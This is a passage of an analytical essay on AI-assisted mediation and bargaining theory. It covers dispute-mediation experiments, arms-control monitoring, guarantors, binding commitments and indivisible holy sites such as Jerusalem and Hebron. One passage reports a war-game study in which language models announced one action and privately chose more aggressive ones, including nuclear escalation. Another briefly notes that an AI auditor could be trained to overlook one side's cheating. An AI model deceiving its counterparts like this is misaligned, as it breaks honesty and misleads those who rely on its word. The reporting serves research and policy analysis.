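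Later researchers studied disputes in which each side wanted something from the other. Much of this work uses a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received a plain one. The seller has refused a refund, believing the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue online about the refund, the reviews and who should apologise, and they earn a bonus for reaching a good agreement.

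In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes of this kind and rate from 1 to 10, after each exchange, how much the dispute needed a mediator. Disputes that later ended without agreement averaged 5.5, and those that ended in agreement averaged 3.2. They also compared the model's suggested messages with those of untrained people in 20 of the disputes. Of 106 people who each judged one dispute, 71 preferred the model's intervention and 35 the human's. Nobody in the recorded disputes received these messages, so the study did not test whether they would have changed the outcome.

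Hale and colleagues then put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes. The disputants reached agreement 81% of the time when the mediator spoke up and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference well within chance. Agreement was more common when the mediators behaved more like a language model. In the half of disputes where the mediators' timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 89% ended in agreement, compared with 71% in the other half. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a similar comparison based on the mediators' reasons for intervening was significant. Mediators who resembled the model may also have had easier disputes.

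### A mediator that knows what both sides want

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play the seller in live disputes, with GPT-4o as the buyer. They assigned each seller to an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. GPT-5 mini decided when the AI mediator should speak, and GPT-5 wrote its messages. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues in dispute to show how much each mattered. The mediators could see both sides' points, so they did not have to persuade anyone to reveal their priorities.

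| | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58% |

The differences are not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. The data are consistent with the AI reducing failures by up to about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or increasing them by up to about 11. Still, close to half of the disputes failed with a mediator that knew how much each side valued each issue, even though walking away meant everyone lost their bonus.

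The AI mediator made the sellers calmer. Their negative emotion averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 before its messages and 0.18 after them, while the human mediators produced no significant change. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores for anger agreed only moderately with people's.

The AI also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, sellers with the AI mediator got better results than those with a human one. The two sides' combined results were also better with the AI, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. These findings support the hope that an AI will be good at finding package deals, at least for people who want to trade.

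In one dispute that Hale and Gratch reproduce, the parties settled the main issue but still failed to reach a deal. A human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the seller agreed to refund the full price. The buyer accepted but wanted the seller's review removed and would not apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then said they did not negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away. On average, sellers gave an apology only 15 of their 100 points, the fewest for any of the four issues. Their priorities also shifted during the dispute. The points they assigned before and after it had a correlation of only 0.58, so a mediator that knew exactly what a party wanted at the start might be wrong by the end.

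The results may not carry over to disputes between two people. Human pairs in the original jersey experiment failed to reach agreement about one time in five, far less often than people facing the AI buyer. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer partly because many human buyers do not get angry enough to need a mediator. The human mediators also had no training, so the trial does not compare AI with professionals. However, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

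Simulations avoid the cost of recruiting people. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate more than 14,000 mediations of 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The models played the mediator and all the parties. The parties had different temperaments, from combative to accommodating, and some mediators could look up the law. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes and found them about equally good in most respects. But a language model told to be combative has nothing at stake, and it may give way where a person would not. Chen and colleagues also found signs of surface-level consensus, in which parties agree outwardly while their real differences remain.

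### What the participants did not have at stake

None of these trials could produce a commitment problem. At Columbia, the computer carried out each accepted division immediately, and in the jersey disputes, the bonus depended only on the terms. A real buyer and seller would have to decide whether the jersey or the refund went first, and each might fear that the other would keep both. Online shops solve this by holding the money. In Powell's example of a growing army, nobody holds the territory in this way, so B would still have a reason to attack even if an AI calmed both leaders and found an ideal package.

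The participants also had little to lose. The jersey bonus was at most $3, and everyone knew they were playing a part. Their anger may have been real, since many gave up the bonus, but forgoing $3 over a review is unlike a parent's refusal to move a child's grave. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Higher stakes give people more reason to settle, but also more reason to lie to the mediator and resent the other side.

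The scoring in the jersey trials cannot represent moral absolutes, such as a refusal to apologise whatever the refund. Participants divide 100 points among four issues, which implies that a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Even putting all 100 points on one issue would only tell the mediator that the other three had no value to the participant. A mediator that relied on these scores would treat a sacred value as a strong preference that could still be traded.

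An AI mediator would probably propose trades often, as the AI did in the jersey disputes. Many of those trades would be taboo to the settlers and refugees whom Ginges and colleagues studied. Some researchers have tried AI mediation on conflicts between cultural values, which are closer to such cases than refund disputes are. But a system trained on ordinary disputes might learn that suggesting an exchange usually helps, and in a negotiation over Jerusalem it could anger both sides well before it detected the problem.

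## Whether an AI mediator could make promises binding

At Columbia, a computer carried out every division that the players accepted. Governments have nothing like it. In the example of a growing army, A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and a patient B attacks first because nothing obliges A to leave it a fair share later. A third party might make this shift in power smaller, make a breach expensive, or take away A's ability to commit one. If A would lose an extra c a year by using force, B attacks only when

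Δ(1 − d) > d + c,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example the left side is 0.24 and d is 0.20. A shift below 0.25 would therefore keep the peace, and so would a penalty above 0.04.

### Disarming in stages

Suppose A's new army will have six divisions, each adding 0.05 to A's chance of winning. A could offer to scrap old divisions worth 0.10 while it builds the new ones. Its chance would then rise by 0.2 to 0.8. After that, A could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a war, so B could keep up to 0.36, more than the 0.32 it expects from fighting now. A would also do better than the 0.48 it expects from fighting now.

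The difficulty is the order of the steps. If A scraps the old divisions first, its chance of winning falls to 0.5, and B can expect 0.40 from attacking immediately. If A builds first, its chance will soon be 0.9, and it will have no reason to scrap anything.

Smaller steps help an impatient B, which can collect extra income in the meantime, but they do not reassure a very patient one. While A has more than 0.25 of growth left, B does better by attacking as soon as the scrapping is finished. Once the second new division is ready, A has only 0.20 left, which B would rather accept than fight over, so A can stop scrapping. The sides would have to make part of the exchange at the same moment. A third party could arrange this by keeping the old tanks in a depot, returning them to A if B attacked and destroying them as the new divisions took the field.

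*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) describes the same difficulty in plans to end civil wars. Rebels can disarm slowly and in return for concessions, but at some point they can no longer defend themselves, and the government need only wait until then. A plan that is 95% safe may look acceptable on paper, but not to the people who would be massacred if it failed.

### Monitoring and its cost in secrets

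Monitoring is the remedy best suited to an AI. A system could compare satellite images, customs records and factories' power use around the clock, and report a new barracks within hours. This would stop A from hiding a larger build-up than agreed, but detecting one would help only if somebody responded. Suppose A carries out the deal above and then openly starts on two more divisions. B could now expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from a war, while giving way would leave it up to 0.28, so it gives way. Because B can foresee this before the deal begins, it has a reason to attack at once.

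Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out how much detection a deal needs. In their model, a secret arms programme costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. An unfinished programme comes to light with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the cheat than punishment would be, and the other side can offer a reward of up to S for compliance, which it withdraws when it discovers cheating. For a patient state, compliance pays if

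[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

When λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1, monitors need only a 17% chance of spotting the programme in each period if success is worth 3, but a 94% chance if it is worth 10. If success is worth 12, even perfect monitors cannot sustain the deal, because the programme might succeed before anyone reacts. Better AI monitoring would therefore make more agreements possible, but it could not stop a state from pursuing a large enough prize that the state might win quickly.

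Monitors also learn things unrelated to the treaty. Suppose B learns from an inspection where A parks its aircraft, which raises B's chance of winning by 0.1 until A moves them. B could then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from attacking immediately, more than the 0.36 it could keep under the deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War although, in their account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what inspectors found to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

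Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors have access to almost any missile site at any time, then decided that it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles became possible partly because American negotiators found a narrower method, a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

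An AI auditor of the kind Forethought proposes could do the same job as that sensor with far more kinds of evidence. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off between openness and safety. In practice, one side may suspect the monitor of favouring its enemy, or fear that the enemy has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Both worries apply to an AI, since its developer could have trained it to overlook one side's cheating, and a system holding both armies' secrets would be an obvious target for spies. False alarms are another danger, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

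Monitoring is harder still when the shift in power comes from AI itself, though Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about this case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that verification has worked best for technologies that inspectors can tell apart from civilian ones and that the economy does not depend on, and they expect a project to build superintelligence to meet both conditions.

Patell and Guest (2026) are more doubtful in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Dangerous abilities may also appear as a by-product of general progress, which makes a peaceful project hard to distinguish from a threatening one.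 An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, adds that some arms control agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may not provide that basis for agreement.

### What a guarantor adds

A guarantor ensures that violations found through monitoring have consequences. Walter tested how much this matters on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them, and nearly all of those negotiations produced at least a ceasefire. But only eight of the wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years.

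An outside power had guaranteed the two sides' safety in six of those eight wars, and every war with such a guarantee reached a lasting settlement. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, two reached a lasting settlement, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter attributes both exceptions to the absence of organised partisan armies to disband. Mediation was only weakly related to the outcome, and that relation could easily be due to chance.

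The guarantees ranged from a personal promise to an occupying army. In Sudan in 1972, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally promised the rebels that they would be safe. The agreement also gave each side half the places in the army's southern command, so the rebels did not depend on his promise alone. In Lebanon in 1976, a large, mostly Syrian force guaranteed an agreement that hardly addressed the political dispute.

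At the end of the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the guerrillas had to gather at known assembly points, where the government's army could have attacked them. Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom stayed at these camps. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe later called this "really vital." In Laos and Vietnam, the outside power withdrew its troops after the settlement, and the fighting resumed.

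Six cases is a small sample, and outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where the fighting is already ending. Walter concedes that sending 10,000 troops or more blurs the line between a negotiated peace and an imposed one. Counting Lebanon as a success is also questionable, since heavy fighting had resumed there by 1978. But later research supports the general finding. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review of many statistical studies, concludes that peacekeepers are strongly linked to reduced violence, despite known problems with the data. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a thesis from King's College London, finds that promising a guarantee works less well than deploying troops with a mandate to intervene.

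Some wars stop without any guarantor. *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, from the University of California institute IGCC, reports that nearly half of the civil wars that end informally do not start again. In these cases, the front lines settle and the armed groups remain in place. This fits Walter's theory, because nobody has to disarm. So a mediator without a guarantor might do better to seek a stable ceasefire than a treaty that merges the armies.

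According to Walter, a guarantee is believable when the guarantor has its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish a breach, and a visible way of showing that it will act, such as troops who would come under fire in any attack. An AI mediator has none of these by default, but it could control something the parties value. Suppose A deposits money abroad, and a program pays it to B as soon as the monitors confirm an attack. Payment would not depend on a parliament's vote or an ally's resolve. At an interest rate of 2%, a deposit worth two and a half years of the territory's income would yield 0.05 of a year's income annually, which is more than the penalty the example requires.

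Patell and Guest find several problems with such deposits. If the bank returns the money after ten years, A can wait until then and attack. A sum that is large today may be trivial to a country that advanced AI has made much richer. And a country strong enough to conquer its rival may be strong enough to take the deposit back. They suggest using computer chips instead of money. A country could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, and the host country could destroy them at the first sign of an attack. The attacker would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

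They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, which would reduce the shift in power itself. If A's six new divisions were armed only with such weapons, they would protect A without helping it conquer B. Nobody yet knows how to build such a weapon that could reliably tell aggression from defence, or how to convince an enemy that its owner could not remove the restriction.

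### Agents that bind themselves

People cannot show each other their intentions, but A and B could each hand their decisions to a program that the other could read. A's program could leave B 0.40 every year unless B attacked or B's program changed, and B's program could keep the peace on the same terms. Each commitment would be conditional on the other, so neither side would have to go first. A's growing strength would also no longer affect the bargain, because nobody in A could use it to reopen the division.

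In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues named commitment as one of four abilities that cooperative AI needs, along with understanding, communication and institutions. They also recognised that agents able to bind themselves could make more convincing threats.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested a simple form of binding commitment with learning agents. In each round, every agent proposes an action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The game carries out the plan if all of them commit; otherwise, each is free to act as it likes. The agents are selfish, and during training each learns how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit.

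One test was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Agents that learned without commitments ended up defecting, while agents that could make commitments learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Zhu and colleagues also tried a mediator program that aimed for the highest combined payoff and gave advice the players could refuse. One version came second, and another, restricted to advice that selfish players would want to follow, did not settle on a stable outcome.

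In a harder game, one player could gain in a round only if the other lost. The agents still learned to take turns when they could commit to several rounds in advance, and each earned an average of 0.5 a round instead of nothing. In a game about paying into a common fund, groups of up to ten reached agreement more than 99% of the time when training also discouraged proposals that left anyone worse off.

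These results show that selfish agents can find good agreements when the game forces them to keep their word, but not how to make promises binding outside a game. In the real world, A's program can control only what A has connected to it. If A's generals still command the tanks, they can ignore a program that promises B 0.40. To bind A, the program would need control of the army, and B would have to be sure that A had no other army.

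Programs that can bind themselves may also do so too early. In the original example, before A's army grows, any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both sides than war. If A's program irrevocably commits to no less than 0.65, B's best reply is to accept 0.35. But B can do better by committing first to no less than 0.45. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, and if they commit before seeing each other's demands, the demands add up to 1.10 and they fight. Some writers call this a commitment race. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off, in which agents that cannot make credible promises miss good deals, while agents that can may extort others or get stuck with a mistaken commitment.

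A mediator could reduce this danger by collecting both sides' commitments and activating them only if they are compatible, much as agents in Zhu's game are bound only if everyone agrees. But this works only if neither side has already bound itself outside the mediation, and the side that does so first gains an advantage.

Large language models are too complicated to read like a short program, so parties would have to judge them partly by how well they had kept their word. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both models announced what they would do and privately chose what they would actually do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

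GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did what they had announced in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of escalation. But when it chose actions in the middle of the range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

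The game invited bluffing, and newer models may behave differently. A model that plays a ruthless leader might still keep a treaty when asked. But a company can most easily build a record for its AI mediator in thousands of small disputes, and in the game, Claude's record in small matters would have misled its opponents about how it would act when the stakes were high.

### Who binds the guarantor

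The objection that a mediator able to punish the parties becomes an arbitrator or even a ruler is partly wrong. An arbitrator decides the terms, while a guarantor can enforce terms that the parties wrote themselves. A guarantor also needs less power than a ruler. In the example, it only has to lower A's payoff from an attack by a little more than 0.04 a year. The Commonwealth troops in Zimbabwe could not have defeated either army, but an attack on them would have drawn in Britain.

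Still, the guarantor must be able to resist the party it restrains, and nothing in the agreement stops it from using that ability for itself. Syria's troops, the guarantor in Lebanon in 1976, stayed until 2005, and Syria dominated the country's politics for much of that time. The Lebanese factions had replaced one commitment problem with another, since Syria could not credibly promise to leave.

Patell and Guest note that a state's intentions may change as its power grows. The same is true of an AI guarantor and whoever controls it. If an American company runs the system, clients in other countries have to trust the American government, which can give the company orders. The company will also replace the model every few months, so the parties would have to trust versions that do not exist yet. Freezing the original version would avoid this but also preserve its mistakes.

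The parties could try to divide control of the guarantor. If A alone can switch it off, it does not bind A. If nobody can, a faulty guarantor might go on punishing an innocent country indefinitely. If switching it off requires both A and B, B can refuse to correct an error that favours it. A panel of neutral states could break the deadlock, and the system could run in several countries so that no single government could seize it. But the parties would then depend on the panel, which might split or give in to the stronger side. The arrangement could still be worth having if the panel was harder to capture than any one guarantor. In the example, A need only believe that it would probably lose the deposit if it attacked.

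That may be impossible if A's new strength comes from an AI so powerful that no panel could resist it. Patell and Guest concede that promises would then be hard to make credible, but point out that rivals may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the leading state would use it. Doubt makes the expected shift smaller. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A's chance of winning will rise by 0.3, and a 20% chance that it will not rise, the expected shift is 0.24. This is just below the threshold, so a patient, risk-neutral B would wait. If an AI mediator then gave B an accurate forecast that A's programme would succeed, B would attack.

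## Whether a stake that cannot be divided can still be settled

So far, A and B have been able to share the income from their territory in any proportion. They could not do that with a throne, or with a shrine that each side believes must be wholly its own. If the stake cannot be divided, the possible outcomes may all lie outside the bargaining range, and then a mediator will find no share that both sides would accept.

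Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could cause a war between rational states but doubts that it often does. He offers two possible examples, the choice of a king of Spain and, within one country, abortion law, but finds neither wholly convincing. The parties can usually add money or a second issue to the bargain. Princes regularly bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties could take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

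He admits that such arrangements often look impossible in practice. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have ruled in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. The throne was indivisible because people would not have accepted sharing it, so a mediator could not have helped by working out the ideal ratio of years.

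### Powell's lottery

Powell argues that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. Suppose A and B dispute a shrine that only one of them can own. As before, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the shrine's value, so fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Now suppose they instead draw a ball from an urn of six white and four black balls, and A gets the shrine if the ball is white. Their chances are the same as in a war, but the draw destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68 would also be better than war for both. This is the same range as for a divisible territory, measured in chances instead of shares.

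The proof works for conflicts of any complexity, as long as both sides agree on the odds. Let p be the probability that A ends up with the prize by fighting, and d the fraction of its value lost if A does. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A, while a random draw with the same odds is worth p, which is more whenever d is above zero. The same is true for B. Because the draw is as risky as the war it replaces, the proof does not need one of Fearon's three assumptions, that leaders dislike gambling.

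Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two firms that expect the same chance of winning in arbitration as in court will choose arbitration because it is cheaper, but they can rely on the award only because a court would enforce it. If the ball is white, B gets nothing from the draw but could still expect 0.32 from a war. To deter B from fighting, a guarantor would have to impose a penalty greater than 0.32. If the ball were black, the penalty on A would have to exceed 0.48. In the example of the growing army, a penalty of just over 0.04 a year was enough. Powell concludes that an indivisible stake is a commitment problem.

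Taking turns requires less of a guarantor. Suppose A holds the shrine for three years in every five and B for the other two. Neither loses it for good, so if both are patient and leave on time, A can expect an average of 0.60 a year and B 0.40, more than either could expect from a war. With these numbers, both sides would keep to the timetable without a guarantor if their yearly discount factors were above about 0.87. But whoever is inside the shrine may be hard to remove. If possession raised B's chance of winning from 0.4 to above 0.5, B could expect more than 0.40 from a war and would refuse to leave.

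### Would anyone agree to the draw?

Powell's proof assumes that the parties care only about who gets the shrine and what is destroyed along the way. But people who draw lots for a shrine agree beforehand that the enemy might own it, and so betray it in a way that people who lose it in battle do not. Suppose that agreeing to a lottery lowers each side's payoff by s, measured as a fraction of the shrine's value. A 60–40 lottery is then better than war for B only if s is below 0.08. The mediator can adjust the odds, but once 2s is more than the fraction that war destroys, which here means s above 0.1, no lottery is better than war for both sides.

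Experiments suggest that people can strongly resist settling a choice by chance. In *Decisions by Coin Toss* (2010), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen asked people about choices in which no argument favoured either option. Participants often opposed tossing a coin even when they agreed that the options were equally good. They objected most in matters of life and death, even when they thought each person should have the same chance of being saved. The Supreme Court of Virginia took a similar view in 2007, when it removed a judge from office partly because he had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas.

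Religious people sometimes use lots for sacred purposes. In the Book of Joshua, the tribes of Israel receive their land by lot. The Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope by having a blindfolded boy draw one of three names, as it did in 2012. But the church shortlists the three candidates first, so every result is acceptable, and its members believe that God guides the boy's hand. Enemies who want the same shrine would not accept losing it in a draw, and they might not worship the same god.

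Ginges and colleagues offered settlers and refugees money and symbolic concessions, not a draw, so their experiments are only indirect evidence of how absolutists would respond to one. A program could easily run a draw that neither side could rig, but fear of cheating is probably a smaller obstacle than objections to gambling with a holy place.

### Why a place comes to seem indivisible

Political scientists disagree about where indivisibility comes from, and their answers imply different tasks for a mediator. *What Is Sacred Space?* (Hassner 2021) starts from what believers think a holy place is. They go there to communicate with the divine, receive blessings and see how the world is ordered. Jews leave written prayers in Jerusalem's Western Wall, for example, because they believe God's presence is stronger there than elsewhere. The better a site serves these purposes, the more central it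 is to the religion and the more willing believers are to fight for it. Believers also want to control who enters and what visitors do because they fear desecration.

On this account, believers see the site as indivisible and irreplaceable, which rules out each of Fearon's remedies. Money and concessions on other issues cannot make up for losing the site, and taking turns fails because believers think the other side's rites defile it. In *holy places*, a summary of his articles, Hassner concludes that division is impossible and that rival groups can share only small folk sites, where sharing matters least.

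The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, one of the holiest places in Christianity, is a partial exception. Six Christian denominations share it under arrangements that the Ottoman government froze in the 1850s. Monks still occasionally fight there, and sharing may be easier for denominations that worship the same god. But a central shrine can evidently be shared if a ruler fixes every detail and nobody may change it.

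In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that the way negotiators justify their claims can make territory indivisible. They choose justifications to gain an advantage, without foreseeing the effects. Some justifications help each side recognise that the other has a legitimate claim, while others appeal to only one audience and lock the parties into their positions. For example, a government that wants a hill for its radar can accept another hill, but one that has told its voters that their ancestors died for the hill cannot. *Territoriality and Beyond* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) quotes a 2009 post in which Goddard calls indivisibility a "contingent outcome", meaning that the same territory might have stayed divisible.

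Monica Toft argues that a state with several discontented groups may fight to keep one region so that others don't leave too. Suppose ten regions might seek independence, each worth 1 to the state, and the state would lose 3 by crushing a revolt but deter the other regions. If only one region would ever ask for independence, the state would do better to let it go. But if the other nine would then leave too, the state would lose 10 by letting the first one go, so it fights and loses 3 over a region worth 1. Toft's argument helps explain why Russia fought two wars to keep Chechnya.

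A mediator could help most with Goddard's problem, if it began early. An AI that had read both sides' speeches could warn a negotiator that a justification would be hard to abandon later, or suggest one that the other side could respect. Toft's problem calls for talks with people outside the immediate dispute. In the example, the state would let the first region go if it expected no more than one other to follow, and an AI could negotiate with all ten at once. But the other nine would have a reason to hide their plans. A mediator could help least with the problem Hassner describes, though he thinks governments can manage some crises by working with the religious authorities who interpret a site's rules.

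In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis argues that holy land can be divided, although shrines and sacred objects generally cannot. Unlike a temple with walls, he argues, a holy land is largely an idea whose borders may not match any territory on a map, so believers can keep the idea whole while politicians divide the ground. Israeli governments declared from 1972 that Gaza was united with Israel forever, then handed over its government in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005. Religious rules can also bend. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, who wore identity tags that read "Protestant B".

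### Jerusalem

The July 2000 talks over Jerusalem fit this distinction between land and shrines. President Clinton brought Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister, and Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, to Camp David. *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2013), a Jerusalem Institute review, reconstructs the summit largely from the participants' memoirs. Israel arrived opposed to any Palestinian sovereignty inside the city limits. Within days, Israeli delegates were telling each other that the municipal boundary was not sacred, and Barak had offered the Palestinians the outer Arab neighbourhoods and two of the four quarters of the Old City. The Palestinians accepted Israeli sovereignty over the Jewish neighbourhoods of East Jerusalem, the Jewish Quarter and the Western Wall.

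At the 2000 Camp David summit, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators could not agree on the platform above the Western Wall. Jews call it the Temple Mount, because their ancient Temple stood there, and Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif, the site of the Dome of the Rock and the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Clinton later wrote that the two sides differed little on how to administer Jerusalem and that the dispute was about sovereignty. Israel was willing to let the Palestinians run the platform if it kept at least symbolic sovereignty, but Arafat refused any Israeli sovereignty there. Negotiators tried many formulas at the summit and in the months after it.

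| Who would hold sovereignty over the platform | Response |
|---|---|
| Israel, with the Palestinians as custodians | Arafat refused |
| The Palestinians above ground and Israel below | Arafat refused |
| God | Barak hinted that he might agree if Arafat did; Arafat refused |
| The UN Security Council, with the Palestinians as custodians | Arafat refused, because no permanent member is an Islamic state |
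| The Organization of the Islamic Conference | The Americans refused, because its members included Iran, Iraq and Libya |
| Neither side, if Israel also gave up sovereignty over the Western Wall | Israel refused |

Arafat objected to each formula, and a more ingenious one would not have removed his objections. He told Clinton that God was sovereign everywhere, "even in the White House". MEMRI (2000), an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, quotes him as refusing to go down in history as the man who confirmed that a Jewish temple lay under the mosques. He also answered to Muslims far beyond the Palestinian territories. An AI could have written many more formulas, but he would probably have rejected any that left Israel with any title to the site.

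Better mediation might still have helped. Barak believed that the talks would continue only if Arafat accepted Clinton's ideas as their basis, but nobody had told Arafat this, and Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, had to apologise for the confusion. Barak also asked Clinton to present an Israeli proposal as an American one. Arafat concluded that the American negotiator Dennis Ross had devised it with Barak, so the disguise probably reduced his trust in the Americans. A mediator that kept an exact record of its messages and refused to disguise their source would have avoided both problems.

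The summit was also the first time that the two sides had seriously discussed Jerusalem. Clinton tried and failed to win over the leaders of Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Tunisia during it. One of Israel's chief rabbis told the Americans only after the summit had failed that he supported God's sovereignty, provided that the existing arrangements at the site continued. An AI mediator could have spent a year sounding out clerics and governments in private, and might have warned Barak against asking for a place where Jews could pray on the platform. According to Martin Indyk, the American ambassador, Barak hoped that this request would win over Israel's religious parties. It convinced Arafat that Israel wanted to undermine Muslim control, and the delegates ended up arguing about whether the First Temple had ever stood there. As Goddard would predict, a justification chosen for one audience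 made the dispute harder to settle.

Postponing the question of Jerusalem did not work either. The Palestinian negotiator Saeb Erekat refused to leave it until last, because Israel would have no reason to be flexible once everything else was settled. Linking issues, which Fearon recommends, works only while both sides still have something to trade.

Negotiators from the two sides met 38 times between the end of the Camp David summit and the start of the second Palestinian uprising in late September. In December, Clinton proposed a new plan that gave the Palestinians sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle East Peace Plans Background*, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement. Clinton left office in January, and Barak lost an election in February. Dan Meridor, a member of the Israeli delegation, had insisted at Camp David that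 the main obstacle was the future of the Palestinian refugees, and the failure of the December plan gives his view some support.

### Hebron

Jews and Muslims have used separate parts of a major shrine in Hebron since 1994. Both believe that Abraham is buried in the building, which Jews call the Cave of the Patriarchs and Muslims call the Ibrahimi Mosque. In February 1994, an Israeli settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot dead 29 Muslims who were praying there. Israel then gave each community its own part of the building, with a separate entrance, and sole use of the whole building on ten days a year.

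The arrangement is close to what Fearon had in mind, and it has outlasted most peace agreements. But the Israeli army imposed it, so it doesn't show that the two communities would have agreed to it. Many Palestinians see it as punishing the victims. The two sides also disagree about how much of the building each has, with Palestinian accounts usually giving Jews more than 60% and settlers' accounts giving Muslims about 80%.

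Israel can also change the arrangement. Unarmed international observers worked in Hebron until early 2019, when Israel refused to renew their mandate. *Israel takes control of Hebron's Ibrahimi Mosque* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that Israel seized planning and construction powers over the site in June 2026. The Palestinian Authority called this a violation of international law (*Israel seizes Ibrahimi Mosque in West Bank*, Reuters in The Express Tribune, 2026). Issa Amro, a Palestinian, sees the shrine as a symbol of Israel's growing grip on the city (*Israelis, Palestinians torn over sacred shrine in city of Hebron*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

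An AI mediator could easily improve the timetable. It could ask each community which days mattered most, propose exchanges and keep a public log of closures. The log would help show whether a closure followed the timetable, as it would on one of the ten Jewish days, or broke it, as it would on any other day. WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, reported one such closure in *Israeli forces close Ibrahimi Mosque to Muslim worshippers in Hebron*, when Israeli forces closed the building to Muslims on 23 October 2026. But the log could not make Israel reopen the building. Israel has soldiers at the entrances, so Muslims have to rely on its restraint. Taking turns has this weakness when possession of a site strengthens the side that holds it.

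### Ayodhya

The dispute at Ayodhya in northern India went through partition, mediation and a binding judgment within ten years. The Babri Mosque had stood there since the sixteenth century, on the supposed site of Ram's birth. Hassner notes that the town draws more than a million pilgrims a year. In December 1992, a crowd of Hindu activists tore the mosque down, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

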